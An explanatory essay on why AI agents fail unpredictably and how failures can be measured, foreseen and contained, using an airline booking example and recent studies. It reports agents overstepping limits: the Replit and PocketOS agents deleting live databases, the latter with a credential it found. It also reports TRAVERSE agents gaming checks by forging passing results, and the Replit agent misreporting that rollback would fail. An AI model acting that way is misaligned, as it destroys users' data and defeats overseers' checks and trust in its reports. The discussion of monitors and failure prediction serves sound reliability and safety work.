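An ambiguous request can make an agent much less reliable. Let *q* be the probability that the agent guesses the intended meaning and *s* the probability that it then does the work correctly. Each run succeeds with probability *q* × *s*. If *q* is 0.6 and *s* is 0.95, the agent succeeds 57% of the time, and the chance of five successes in a row is about 6%. If the customer asks for the direct flight, *q* becomes 1 and the chance of five in a row rises to 77%, even though the agent is no better at booking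 flights.

Showing the different results to people who have seen only the request can help show where the variation comes from. It comes from the request if they would accept all the results, and from the agent if they would reject some. The agent that skips the fare rules and charges a fee the customer does not owe has made a mistake under any reading of the request. Another test is to clarify the request and repeat the runs, since variation caused by the ambiguity should then disappear.

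The two can also overlap. If the customer's profile states a preference for direct flights and the agent checks the profile on only some runs, the request was vague, but the agent could have resolved the ambiguity.

### What a question costs

The agent could ask which flight the customer prefers. Asking is worthwhile if the chance of a wrong guess multiplied by the cost of correcting it is greater than the cost of asking. If a wrong booking costs £60 to correct and a question costs £2 in delay and annoyance, the agent should ask whenever its chance of guessing wrong is above about 3% (2 / 60). It should never ask about a seat preference that costs 50p to change.

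An agent's question delays the job longer when nobody is there to answer it. A customer in a live chat can reply in seconds, but a question sent at midnight may go unanswered until morning, and the last seat may be gone by then. Frequent questions also defeat the purpose of handing the job over, especially if the agent could have looked up the answers.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did not measure how well agents make this choice. Their simulated user offered an explanation after a failed attempt, so the agents did not have to notice the ambiguity themselves, and they could try again without penalty. A booking agent, however, has to recognise that it is guessing before it charges the customer's card.

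## Whether failures are random, and whether they can be foreseen

"Unpredictable" can mean that an agent's failures vary when it repeats the same task, or that nobody can tell in advance that it will fail. An agent can have either fault without the other. A deterministic booking agent that mishandles "Friday AM" makes the same mistake every time, but would still surprise an airline that had only tested "Friday morning". An agent that fails on a random third of its group bookings is erratic, but the airline can at least foresee that group bookings are risky.

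### Bias and variance

Statisticians split error into bias, which is the same on every run, and variance, which differs between runs. Suppose a customer owes no change fee, but the agent sometimes charges £20. If the error of a run is the square of the overcharge, then:

average error = bias² + variance

The bias is the average overcharge, and the variance is the average squared difference between each run's overcharge and that average. An agent that overcharges on one run in five charges £4 too much on average, so its bias² is 16.

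| How often the agent overcharges | Average error | Bias² | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every run | 400 | 400 | 0 | 0% |
| One run in five | 80 | 16 | 64 | 80% |
| One run in 100 | 4 | 0.04 | 3.96 | 99% |

In this example, the share in the last column always equals the success rate, so a high share can simply mean that the agent rarely fails.

### The Hot Mess study

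In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured this share for Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The research came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. The researchers generally sampled each question at least 30 times. For software repairs, they recorded which of the project's tests the agent's code passed on each run and compared that with a full pass.

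Variance accounted for a larger share of the error as the model reasoned longer and took more actions. Harder questions usually take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning or actions than the median had a clearly higher share of error due to variance than the shorter ones, though the two groups were about equally accurate.

This doesn't show that longer reasoning makes a model inconsistent, because the share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4 when the researchers set a larger reasoning budget. An unusually long attempt may be a sign that the model is already having trouble. In the multiple-choice tests, each sample also came with a different random set of worked examples, so some of the measured variance is a response to changed input, which is a matter of robustness.

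The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate, and on easy questions the share of error due to variance fell as size increased. On the hardest questions, that share tended to rise because bias shrank faster than variance, but the researchers call this trend noisy.

### What the critics dispute

Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM objected in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (LessWrong, 2026) that calling the share "incoherence" suggests a confused system, when a model with almost no error could have a share near 100%. The last row of the table above is such a case. The objection is sound, so the share alone does not indicate how much harm a system might do.

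Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's authors, replied that the measure describes what failures look like, not how often they happen. He apologised for sloppy passages in the accompanying blog post and revised it. Another reply, apparently also from the team, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, according to the comments on *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*.

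They also disagree about model size. RobertM argues that in most of the experiments the share stayed the same or fell as models grew. Sohl-Dickstein says it rose with intelligence in two of three settings. But one of those two is a survey in which people ranked the intelligence and coherence of AI models, animals, people and organisations, and in the other, small models learned to imitate an optimisation program. Neither is good evidence about whether larger models make more consistent agents.

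*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for why longer reasoning is less consistent. A long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one, so the pattern would come from the questions, not the models. This weakens the study's claim about models, but it matters less to a company running an agent, because the agent's longer runs would be less consistent either way.

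*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure groups together failures with different causes and fixes. This is surely true for agents, since a random draw, a rule lost in compaction and a slow fare database could all make the result vary, and the measure would not distinguish them.

### Newer models often repeat their mistakes

Some studies of newer models suggest that many errors are systematic, although their designs differ from that of Hägele and colleagues. In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked models 47 questions that mortgage officers put to a software assistant, such as which deposits count as large. For each question and answer, they generated two sets of documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 10.7 times as likely to get the second set wrong when it got the first wrong as when it got the first right. For GPT-5.5 the ratio was 6.8. The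 researchers conclude that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs rather than chance.

The ratio can't establish this, because random errors also cluster on hard questions, as an agent's wrong steps do on hard tasks. A better test is whether the model gives the same wrong answer twice. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) showed models images of tangled paths and had them name a sequence of eight colours, three times per image. When two runs both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 46.5% of the time for GPT-5.4 and 74.3% for GLM-4.6V. Random guessing would almost never produce a match, because so many sequences are possible. These errors are largely systematic, though GPT-5.4's two wrong answers still differed more often than they matched.

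Different models can also fail in the same situations. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) studied cases where a system had every fact right but chose the wrong action. All 14 of the competent fast systems it tested made this error in the same 141 states, when none would be expected by chance. GPT-6.1, which deliberates before acting, chose correctly in 88% of all the states it faced but in only 40% of those 141.

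These three studies tested single answers or decisions. Hägele and colleagues found that variance contributed more to errors in long attempts than in short ones, so an agent may repeat the same mistakes on short tasks but fail in different ways on long ones.

### Two agents that predict their own success

Even if an agent's failures are random, a good warning would let the airline send doubtful bookings to a clerk. The simplest warning is the agent's own confidence. Suppose two agents each handle 130 bookings and get 91 right, or 70%. The first reports 70% confidence on every booking. The second reports 95% on 80 bookings, of which 76 succeed, and 30% on the other 50, of which 15 succeed.

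Both are perfectly calibrated, because their confidence matches their actual rate of success. Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting runs into groups with similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and success:

calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |success rate in group *b* − average confidence in group *b*|

*N* is the total number of runs and *n*ᵦ is the number in group *b*. Both agents have a calibration error of 0, but only the discerning agent's confidence scores can help the airline find failures. Checking its 50 low-confidence bookings would catch 35 of its 39 failures. Checking 50 of the cautious agent's bookings would catch about 15, because the airline would have to pick them at random.

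This difference is called discrimination and is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 for the cautious agent, the same as guessing, and 0.87 for the discerning one.

The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average of (*c* − *y*)² over all runs, where *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better, and the cautious agent scores 0.21 and the discerning agent 0.11. An agent gets its best expected score by stating its actual estimate of the probability of success.

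### The Princeton confidence results

Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after every run and found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on the customer service test, τ-bench, but not on the research questions in GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. Princeton's *Key Findings* page says that discrimination "stagnates", which fits GAIA better than τ-bench.

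Higher accuracy alone could explain part of the gain in calibration. An agent that always reports 90% confidence is badly calibrated if it succeeds half the time and quite well calibrated if it succeeds 85% of the time, even though it is no better at recognising its own failures. Flawed tests can also distort the measurement. Some tasks in the full τ-bench set had wrong answer keys, so an agent that solved them correctly was marked as failing and looked overconfident. Calibration improved when the researchers kept only the sound tasks.

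These ratings came after the work was done, so an airline could use them to decide which bookings to check, but not to prevent a wrong charge.

### Confidence before, during and after a run

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues gave an agent 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent running on the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success before the work began, at three points during it, and after reading the finished code.

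| Model | Actual success | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three were badly overconfident, and seeing the finished code did not help. The differences between the last two columns are within the margin of error. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer. In one case, an agent gave a task a 45% chance of success beforehand because the solution depended on a setting name it could not look up. After seeing a tidy solution, the reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82%, but the solution failed.

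The agents' confidence fell during 97% of Claude's tasks and 71% of GPT's. But it fell by about as much on successful runs as on failed ones, so an operator who stepped in whenever confidence fell would interrupt many runs that were going to succeed.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. For GPT, this lowered all the estimates by about the same amount and made them no better at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones. A simple statistical rescaling of the original estimates worked better, cutting the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. Operators with a record of past results can therefore correct poor calibration afterwards, but rescaling does not change which runs the agent is more confident about.

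Research agents' final confidence is more informative. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models answer hard research questions, eight times each, and state their confidence at every step. Confidence at the end separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities exceeded 0.60, and all were still below 0.70 when the models were 90% of the way through.

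The researchers attribute this to agents changing direction. In one task, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches as it tried different combinations of clues. The next step led to the right man, and its confidence rose to 95%. The early ratings applied to searches that the agent later abandoned. On one of the three benchmarks, 87% of runs contained at least one change of direction.

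The two studies probably reach different conclusions about final confidence because their tasks differ. A research agent can compare its answer with the clues in the question, whereas the code reviewers could not run the tests that would decide the result.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

Some published monitors, programs that watch a run and predict whether it will fail, have AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that such scores can come almost entirely from recognising hard tasks.

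Their example uses two programming tasks, each with ten runs by the same agent. The agent solves one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores what happens in each run and scores it by its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90. The ten successes and ten failures make 100 success-failure pairs, of which the predictor ranks 81 correctly, ranks one wrongly and ties 18. But within each task its AUROC is 0.5, because every run of that task gets the same score.

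In the large collections of runs the researchers examined, more than 99.9% of the pairs involved different tasks or models. The table shows the results for about 80,000 coding runs.

| What the predictor used | AUROC over all runs | AUROC within a task |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Only the failure rate for that task and model | 0.95 | 0.50 |

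In runs with three Llama 3 models, which are old, predictions within a task improved as the run went on, although the later figures exclude runs that had already ended. In 67,000 runs with the stronger Qwen3-Coder, predictions within a task were no better than chance even after 20 turns. Early predictions were also weak when the researchers based them on the internal activity of two other models, so the problem is probably not just that agents describe their doubts badly.

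A company can still use predictions of difficulty to decide which tasks to give an agent or where to use more computing. Deciding whether to stop a run requires much better information, because stopping a good run wastes its work. In a simulation with a fixed token budget, stopping runs early increased the number of tasks solved only when the AUROC within a task reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

Training can improve an agent's forecasts, but it seems to help mostly with recognising hard tasks. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by rewarding it when its stated confidence matched the outcome. In a simulated household, the model's calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was still much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad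 one at the same task.

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) trains a monitor on pairs of successful and failed runs of the same coding task. The monitor's alarm is set to stop only a fixed share of the runs that would have succeeded. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report that the system cut token use by 14.6% to 20.4% when this share was 5%. This suggests that coding runs contain some usable warning signs, though the saving doesn't show how early they appear.

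### Looking for mistakes in finished runs

Models are also poor at finding mistakes in finished runs, which should be easier than predicting them. Rahman and colleagues asked six strong models to find the first mistake in runs from TRAVERSE, their benchmark of human-labelled trajectories. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on software runs, finding the exact step in 26.8% of failed runs, and GPT-5.5 did best on computer-use runs, finding it in 32.3%. A perfect score is unrealistic because people don't always agree on the exact step. But even when an answer within three steps counted as correct, GPT-5.5 succeeded only about half the time on each set.

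The researchers describe judging whether a run failed at all as far easier. The best scores on this were about 70 for software and 88 for computer use, on a 0–100 scale that combines the share of failures caught with the share of reported failures that were real. However, so many runs had failed that a judge calling every run a failure would have scored about 68 and 86.

The models also made different kinds of errors. On software runs, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failures but, judging by its published scores, also flagged about 55% of the correct runs. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged about 17% of the correct runs but caught only 32% of the failures. An airline that used GPT-5.5 this way would have its clerks check many good bookings, while one that used Opus 4.6 would miss most of the bad ones. Rahman and colleagues got better results from a small model trained to find mistakes. That model can also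 help choose among several runs.

### Rare failures without warning

The value of a warning depends on what checks and mistakes cost. Suppose an airline handles 1,000 booking changes, 120 of them for groups. One agent gets 100 wrong, all of them group bookings. Another gets only ten wrong, but they are scattered among the 1,000 with no warning sign.

If a check costs £3, the airline can pay a clerk £360 to check every group booking and catch all the failures of the less accurate agent. To catch the other agent's ten failures, it would have to check all 1,000 bookings for £3,000, and the clerk may well miss some because only one booking in 100 is wrong. If the airline checks nothing and each wrong booking costs £200 to put right, the ten failures cost £2,000. That is more than five times the £360 it would spend on checks for the less accurate agent, which fails ten times as often.

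A system that fails rarely but unpredictably can be better than one that fails in expected ways, although Rabanser and colleagues argue that the predictable system is better. If a wrong booking cost £20 to put right, the ten scattered failures would cost £200, less than checking the group bookings. In this example, the more accurate agent is cheaper as long as a failure costs less than £36.

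## Reducing failures and limiting their damage

If an airline's agent handles 10,000 booking changes a day and fails 1% of the time, it fails 100 times a day. The damage depends largely on whether the airline can undo the failures. If the agent wrongly charges 100 passengers a £20 fee, the airline can correct this with £2,000 in refunds and some apologies. But if the agent cancels a passenger's seat on a full flight and someone else buys it, a refund will not give the passenger the seat back. An agent that fails twice as often may be the better choice if all its failures are wrong fees.

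### Minor breaches and permanent losses

Rabanser and colleagues had a language model check each customer service run against four rules. The agent had to verify the customer's identity, make only authorised changes, charge and refund the correct amounts, and follow the policy even when a customer tried to get round it. Charging or refunding the wrong amount was the most common breach. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and serious breaches were rare.

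The researchers define an agent's risk as:

risk = probability of a breach × average severity of a breach

A minor breach has a severity of 0.25, a moderate one 0.5 and a serious one 1. An agent that commits a minor breach on 4% of runs therefore has the same risk, 0.01, as one that commits a serious breach on 1%. This scale seems too compressed, because it treats a serious breach as only four times as bad as a minor one. Disclosing passengers' records could easily cost an airline thousands of times as much as a wrong fee.

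An agent can also do harm and still pass its test. Rahman and colleagues audited the 2,518 runs behind their TRAVERSE benchmark and found 65 unsafe actions, most of them serious deletions or other destructive changes to files and databases. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent had not acknowledged any risk. In one run that the test recorded as solved, the agent responded to a full disk by clearing the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

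At most 2.6% of the runs contained such an action. The count is uncertain because two language models judged the runs, and they disagreed most on this question. A simple text search for dangerous commands missed 77% of the actions, so a company can't rely on one to find them. Some agents also faked success by writing placeholder solutions or forging a passing check, mostly on open-ended scientific tasks that had no automatic test to detect this.

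### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit, a platform for building software. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. It was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data. According to Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, a rollback covers database changes.

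When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can give a plausible but false account of its behaviour. The freeze clearly did not block the agent's access to the live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving rollbacks and starting work on a planning-only mode for the agent.

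A similar case in April 2026 involved PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a separate system for testing, when it found that some login credentials did not match. According to AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent tried to fix the problem without stopping to ask for help. It deleted a storage volume that held the live database at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

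Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token, which works like a password for software, on the user's machine. Railway offered tokens limited to a single project, but this one covered the whole account. Railway's website delayed deletions by 48 hours to let users change their minds, but the programming interface the agent used deleted the volume immediately.

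Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports the founder's claim that the same command also wiped the backups and caused a 30-hour outage. Railway says the backups only appeared to be unavailable and that it had further copies elsewhere. It recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware reports that deletions through the programming interface now also have the 48-hour delay.

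In the PocketOS case, a single command did the damage, so a monitor that reviewed the run afterwards would have been too late. Testing would probably not have revealed the danger either. If an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of taking such an action on each run, a test of 300 runs has a 3% chance of showing it.

### Rules for mistakes that recur

Deterministic inference makes an agent's mistakes repeatable, and external notes preserve facts it might lose. If an agent tends to skip the same step, rules in the harness can prevent that, which the other two methods do not.

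One Terminal-Bench task, for example, requires a server that keeps running after the agent has finished. In a failed run, the agent wrote a working server, confirmed that it responded and ended its turn. But it had started the server inside its own session, so the server shut down when the session closed.

Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *FIRE*, wrote rules for such cases. They ran the agent twice on each task, read the failed runs and looked for a recognisable situation that preceded the failure. Each rule first checks whether the task description contains certain phrases, such as a request for a server that stays available, and then monitors the agent's actions. If the agent tries to finish without starting the server in a separate session and testing it, the harness prompts it to do both. Other rules block an action, such as opening a damaged database before copying it. The rules contain no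 task names or expected answers.

Agarwal and Jain co-founded Failproof AI, which develops the software that applied the rules, so they have a financial interest in the results. They disclose this and have released their rules and the outcome of each run.

They tested three versions of GPT-5.6 on 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, with two attempts per task.

| Model | Solved at least once | Solved both times | Change in cost |
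|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 69.0% → 72.4% | 50.6% → 54.0% | −5.2% |
| Terra | 73.6% → 80.5% | 55.2% → 60.9% | +0.9% |
| Sol | 86.2% → 87.4% | 64.4% → 73.6% | +47.7% |

With the rules, Sol solved eight more tasks on both attempts, but only one more on at least one attempt. The rules therefore mostly helped it solve more reliably the tasks it could already solve. The average success rate rose by three to six percentage points for each model, but none of these increases is statistically significant on its own.

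Sol's result is also the hardest to interpret. Its rules were much broader than the others and intervened on 81 of the 87 tasks, which raised the cost by nearly half. Some of the improvement may have come from the additional work.

A randomised trial with Terra addressed this kind of doubt. It included all 14 tasks that Terra's rules covered and 16 that they did not, with two attempts at each task under five conditions. The table shows the results for the 14 covered tasks.

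| Condition | Successful attempts out of 28 |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 11 |
| The rules | 17 |
| A general reminder to review the work, at the same moments as the rules | 10 |
| An instruction to verify the result before stopping | 11 |
| An instruction to reconsider the solution | 12 |

General reminders to check made practically no difference. In the main comparison, the rules produced a gain of 25 percentage points over a general reminder given at the same moments (p = 0.061). If the content of the rules made no difference, a gap this large would occur about 6% of the time, slightly above the usual 5% threshold.

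The agent's behaviour is better evidence that the content mattered. With the rules, the agent carried out the intended procedure in 22 of the 24 attempts that a program could check, compared with 11 to 14 under the other conditions. Only 12 of those 22 attempts succeeded. On one task, the agent followed the rule both times but failed because it could not write the required program.

The trial used tasks from the same set that Agarwal and Jain had used to develop the rules, so it does not show that the rules would help with new tasks. This matters less to a company whose agent does a fixed job and will probably face the same situations again. Writing good rules takes skill, though. Agarwal and Jain tried 13 configurations for Terra and discarded several broad rules that did nothing or coincided with new failures.

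This method suits the airline's intermittent failure. If the harness blocks every charge until the agent has looked up the fare rules, the agent cannot skip that step, whatever token the sampler draws, but it could still misread the rules.

### Choosing the best of several runs

Retrying a task requires a way to recognise a good attempt. Rahman and colleagues used Scout, the small model they had trained to find mistakes, to score finished runs and keep the best. On Terminal-Bench this raised success from 81.8% for a single run to 90.2%, eliminating nearly half the failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model, reached 84.3% when choosing from the same runs, and Gemini 3 Flash reached 80.9%, slightly below the single-run rate.

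The improvement on Terminal-Bench took about five runs per task, so the agent used roughly five times as much computing power. The gains were smaller on software repairs (2.4 percentage points) and biological data analysis (3.1 points). Scout may have done best on Terminal-Bench because most of its training runs came from terminal tasks. Choosing between runs can't help with a task that the agent fails every time.

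The unused runs must also do no harm, so each attempt at a booking change would need its own copy of the database. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) raises the same problem for agents that work on a user's own computer, because there is only one. It proposes generating several possible actions at each turn and having a language model choose which one to carry out. The rejected actions then have no effect, though a bad choice can still do damage.

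### Voting on single steps

Voting is a simpler way to choose. The harness samples several possible next actions and carries out the most common one. If the booking agent checks the fare rules in most samples, voting filters out the occasional sample that skips this step.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues keep sampling until one action is *k* votes ahead of every other. If each sample is right with probability *p* and all the wrong samples agree on one alternative, which is the worst case, the right action wins with probability:

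P(right action wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^k)

| Chance that one sample is right | Lead of 1 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 99.9% | 99.998% |
| 60% | 60% | 77% | 88% |
| 40% | 40% | 23% | 12% |

In the top row, reaching a three-vote lead takes about four samples on average. The bottom row shows that voting makes matters worse when a wrong action is more likely than the right one. The formula also assumes that the samples err independently.

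Meyerson and colleagues applied the method to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The 20-disc version takes just over a million moves, and their system made them all without an error. It used a separate model call for each move and gave each call only the information it needed, so earlier text could not interfere with the reply. It also discarded badly formatted replies, which tended to contain other mistakes.

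The formula shows why such a long task is possible. If 1% of samples are wrong, a lead of three leaves about one expected error in a million moves, and a lead of four leaves about one in 100 million. But the puzzle is unusually favourable because the steps were known in advance and the system could compare two proposed moves exactly.

Voting has done much worse on websites. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), the success rate on one set of web tasks fell from 22.6% with one candidate action to 15.1% with a vote among 20 candidates. The paper suggests that votes for the same action were split between different wordings of it, which can let a wrong action win.

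More recently, *Bel* (November 2026) tested agents that operate programs by looking at the screen. Majority voting helped little on its six test sets, even with more samples. Bel's method, which scores the candidates instead of counting them, kept improving up to eight samples. In one example, the agent was looking for a trip to Rome, but the destination field still contained Beijing. Majority voting and every other method except Bel's chose to tap "Search".

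Voting on the final results of whole runs has the same weakness. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* found that it raised accuracy by at most two percentage points, because agents often repeated the same mistake. Answering only when three runs agreed helped more, raising accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, although it left 38% to 46% of questions unanswered.

An airline could check for agreement before changing a booking. The agent would propose a change and a fee three times. If all three proposals matched, the harness would carry out the change, and if they didn't, it would send the change to a clerk. This would catch many random mistakes, but not a misunderstanding that the agent repeats every time.

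### Limiting what the agent can do

A fixed workflow leaves fewer decisions to chance. In the booking example, ordinary software could search for flights, retrieve the fare rules and calculate the fee, while the model only interpreted the customer's message and explained the options. The software would never skip the fare rules. It could also check each result before the next step, so an early mistake would be less likely to spread. However, a fixed workflow can't handle a request its designers did not expect, such as splitting a family's booking between two flights.

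Permission limits restrict the damage an agent can do, although they do not make it more accurate. They also remain in force when compaction removes an instruction, because the tool enforces them. A token limited to the staging environment would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, no matter how the agent had interpreted its task. Such limits work only if the agent can't bypass them, and the PocketOS agent used a token it had found in a file.

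Delaying a destructive action can make it reversible. Abdelwahab sums up Railway's approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". An airline could similarly hold a cancelled seat for an hour before offering it again, at the risk of losing a sale.

Where no delay is possible, a person can approve the action first. This can stop mistakes that nobody anticipated, if the reviewer notices them. If each of 10,000 daily booking changes took 30 seconds to approve, the work would take 83 hours a day and need more than ten people. If only 200 of those changes involved something the airline could not undo, approving just those would take less than two hours. A clerk with fewer requests to approve is also more likely to read each one properly.

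**Checkpoints.** A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's state that the harness can restore after a failure. Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs and found that restoring the agent's own state to just before the original mistake would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated the mistake. In the other four, the error had reached shared information, which restoring one agent would not correct.

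The estimate may be too pessimistic when the agent chose its plan partly by chance, since a second attempt could produce a better one. Wang and colleagues did not rerun the agents to test this. But the 95 runs were in one respect easy cases for a checkpoint, because almost none of them changed anything outside the agent's own environment. Restoring the booking agent would not withdraw an email already sent to the customer, and the restored agent might repeat a payment.

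A checkpoint also can't detect that something has gone wrong. Wang and colleagues judged which controls would both have noticed the error and been able to act on it:

| Control | Share of the 95 failed runs |
|---|---|
| A separate judge that reads evidence the agent ignored | 74% |
| An agreed statement of the task and its limits | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% |
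| A rule that stops runs that have stalled | 40% |
| A record of where each stored fact came from | 38% |
| Review by a person | 33% |

These shares cover the failures each control could have reached, but it would not necessarily have prevented them all. The share for a separate judge looks especially optimistic because strong models often missed failures or flagged correct runs when Rahman and colleagues tested them as judges.

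### How companies run agents

The best available survey, *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), suggests that companies rely mainly on such limits. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 agents that were in use or on trial.

Of the 20 teams, 16 used fixed workflows. One agent, which helps clinicians obtain insurance approval, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It works independently within each step but can't change the order. Only one team let its agent explore without such restrictions. That team ran the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can't reach live systems, and used strict automated checks.

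In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. People checked the output of 74% of the agents. About half the agents served the company's own employees, who can catch mistakes before they reach a customer. One agent that investigated system faults could write reports for engineers but could not change the live system. Agents that dealt with outside customers often followed fixed sequences of actions and required approval at critical steps.

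Most teams could accept the delay from checks and approvals. Two thirds of the agents in the survey had minutes or longer to respond, and teams reported that even these slower agents were much faster than people doing the same work. Upgrading to a newer model to improve reliability was sometimes difficult. Some teams kept older models because an upgrade would have broken instructions and software written around the old model's behaviour.

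Pan and colleagues conclude that companies deliberately give up capability to gain control. The survey can't show how much the limits improved reliability, because it did not compare similar agents with and without them. It also drew heavily on the researchers' own contacts and on teams that had successfully deployed an agent. The figures are a year old, so companies may well allow newer models more steps now.

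### Reviewed and unattended agents

An agent that acts alone needs to be more reliable than one whose work is reviewed by a person. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant but unacceptable without supervision. They point to coding assistants, which became popular despite imperfect reliability because programmers review the code before using it.

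This depends on when the review takes place. A programmer who reads a proposed change before accepting it can catch a mistake. An assistant that can send commands to a live database without review is acting unattended when it does so, even if the programmer is at the keyboard. The PocketOS agent was a coding assistant, but nobody reviewed the command before it deleted the volume. A company therefore has to decide which actions need review, not just whether the product is an assistant.

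Review also has to take less time than doing the work. A clerk can compare a proposed fee with the fare rules in seconds, but checking a long research task may take as long as repeating it. A reviewer who reads only the final report could miss a deleted file or an invented result.

Tighter limits also make an agent less useful. Suppose an unrestricted agent attempts all 10,000 booking changes a day and causes serious, permanent damage in ten. A restricted version passes 1,500 unusual requests to clerks at £3 each and avoids the damage. The restrictions cost £4,500 a day, so they pay for themselves only if these failures cost more than £450 each on average. If the restrictions prevent only half of the failures, the threshold rises to £900.
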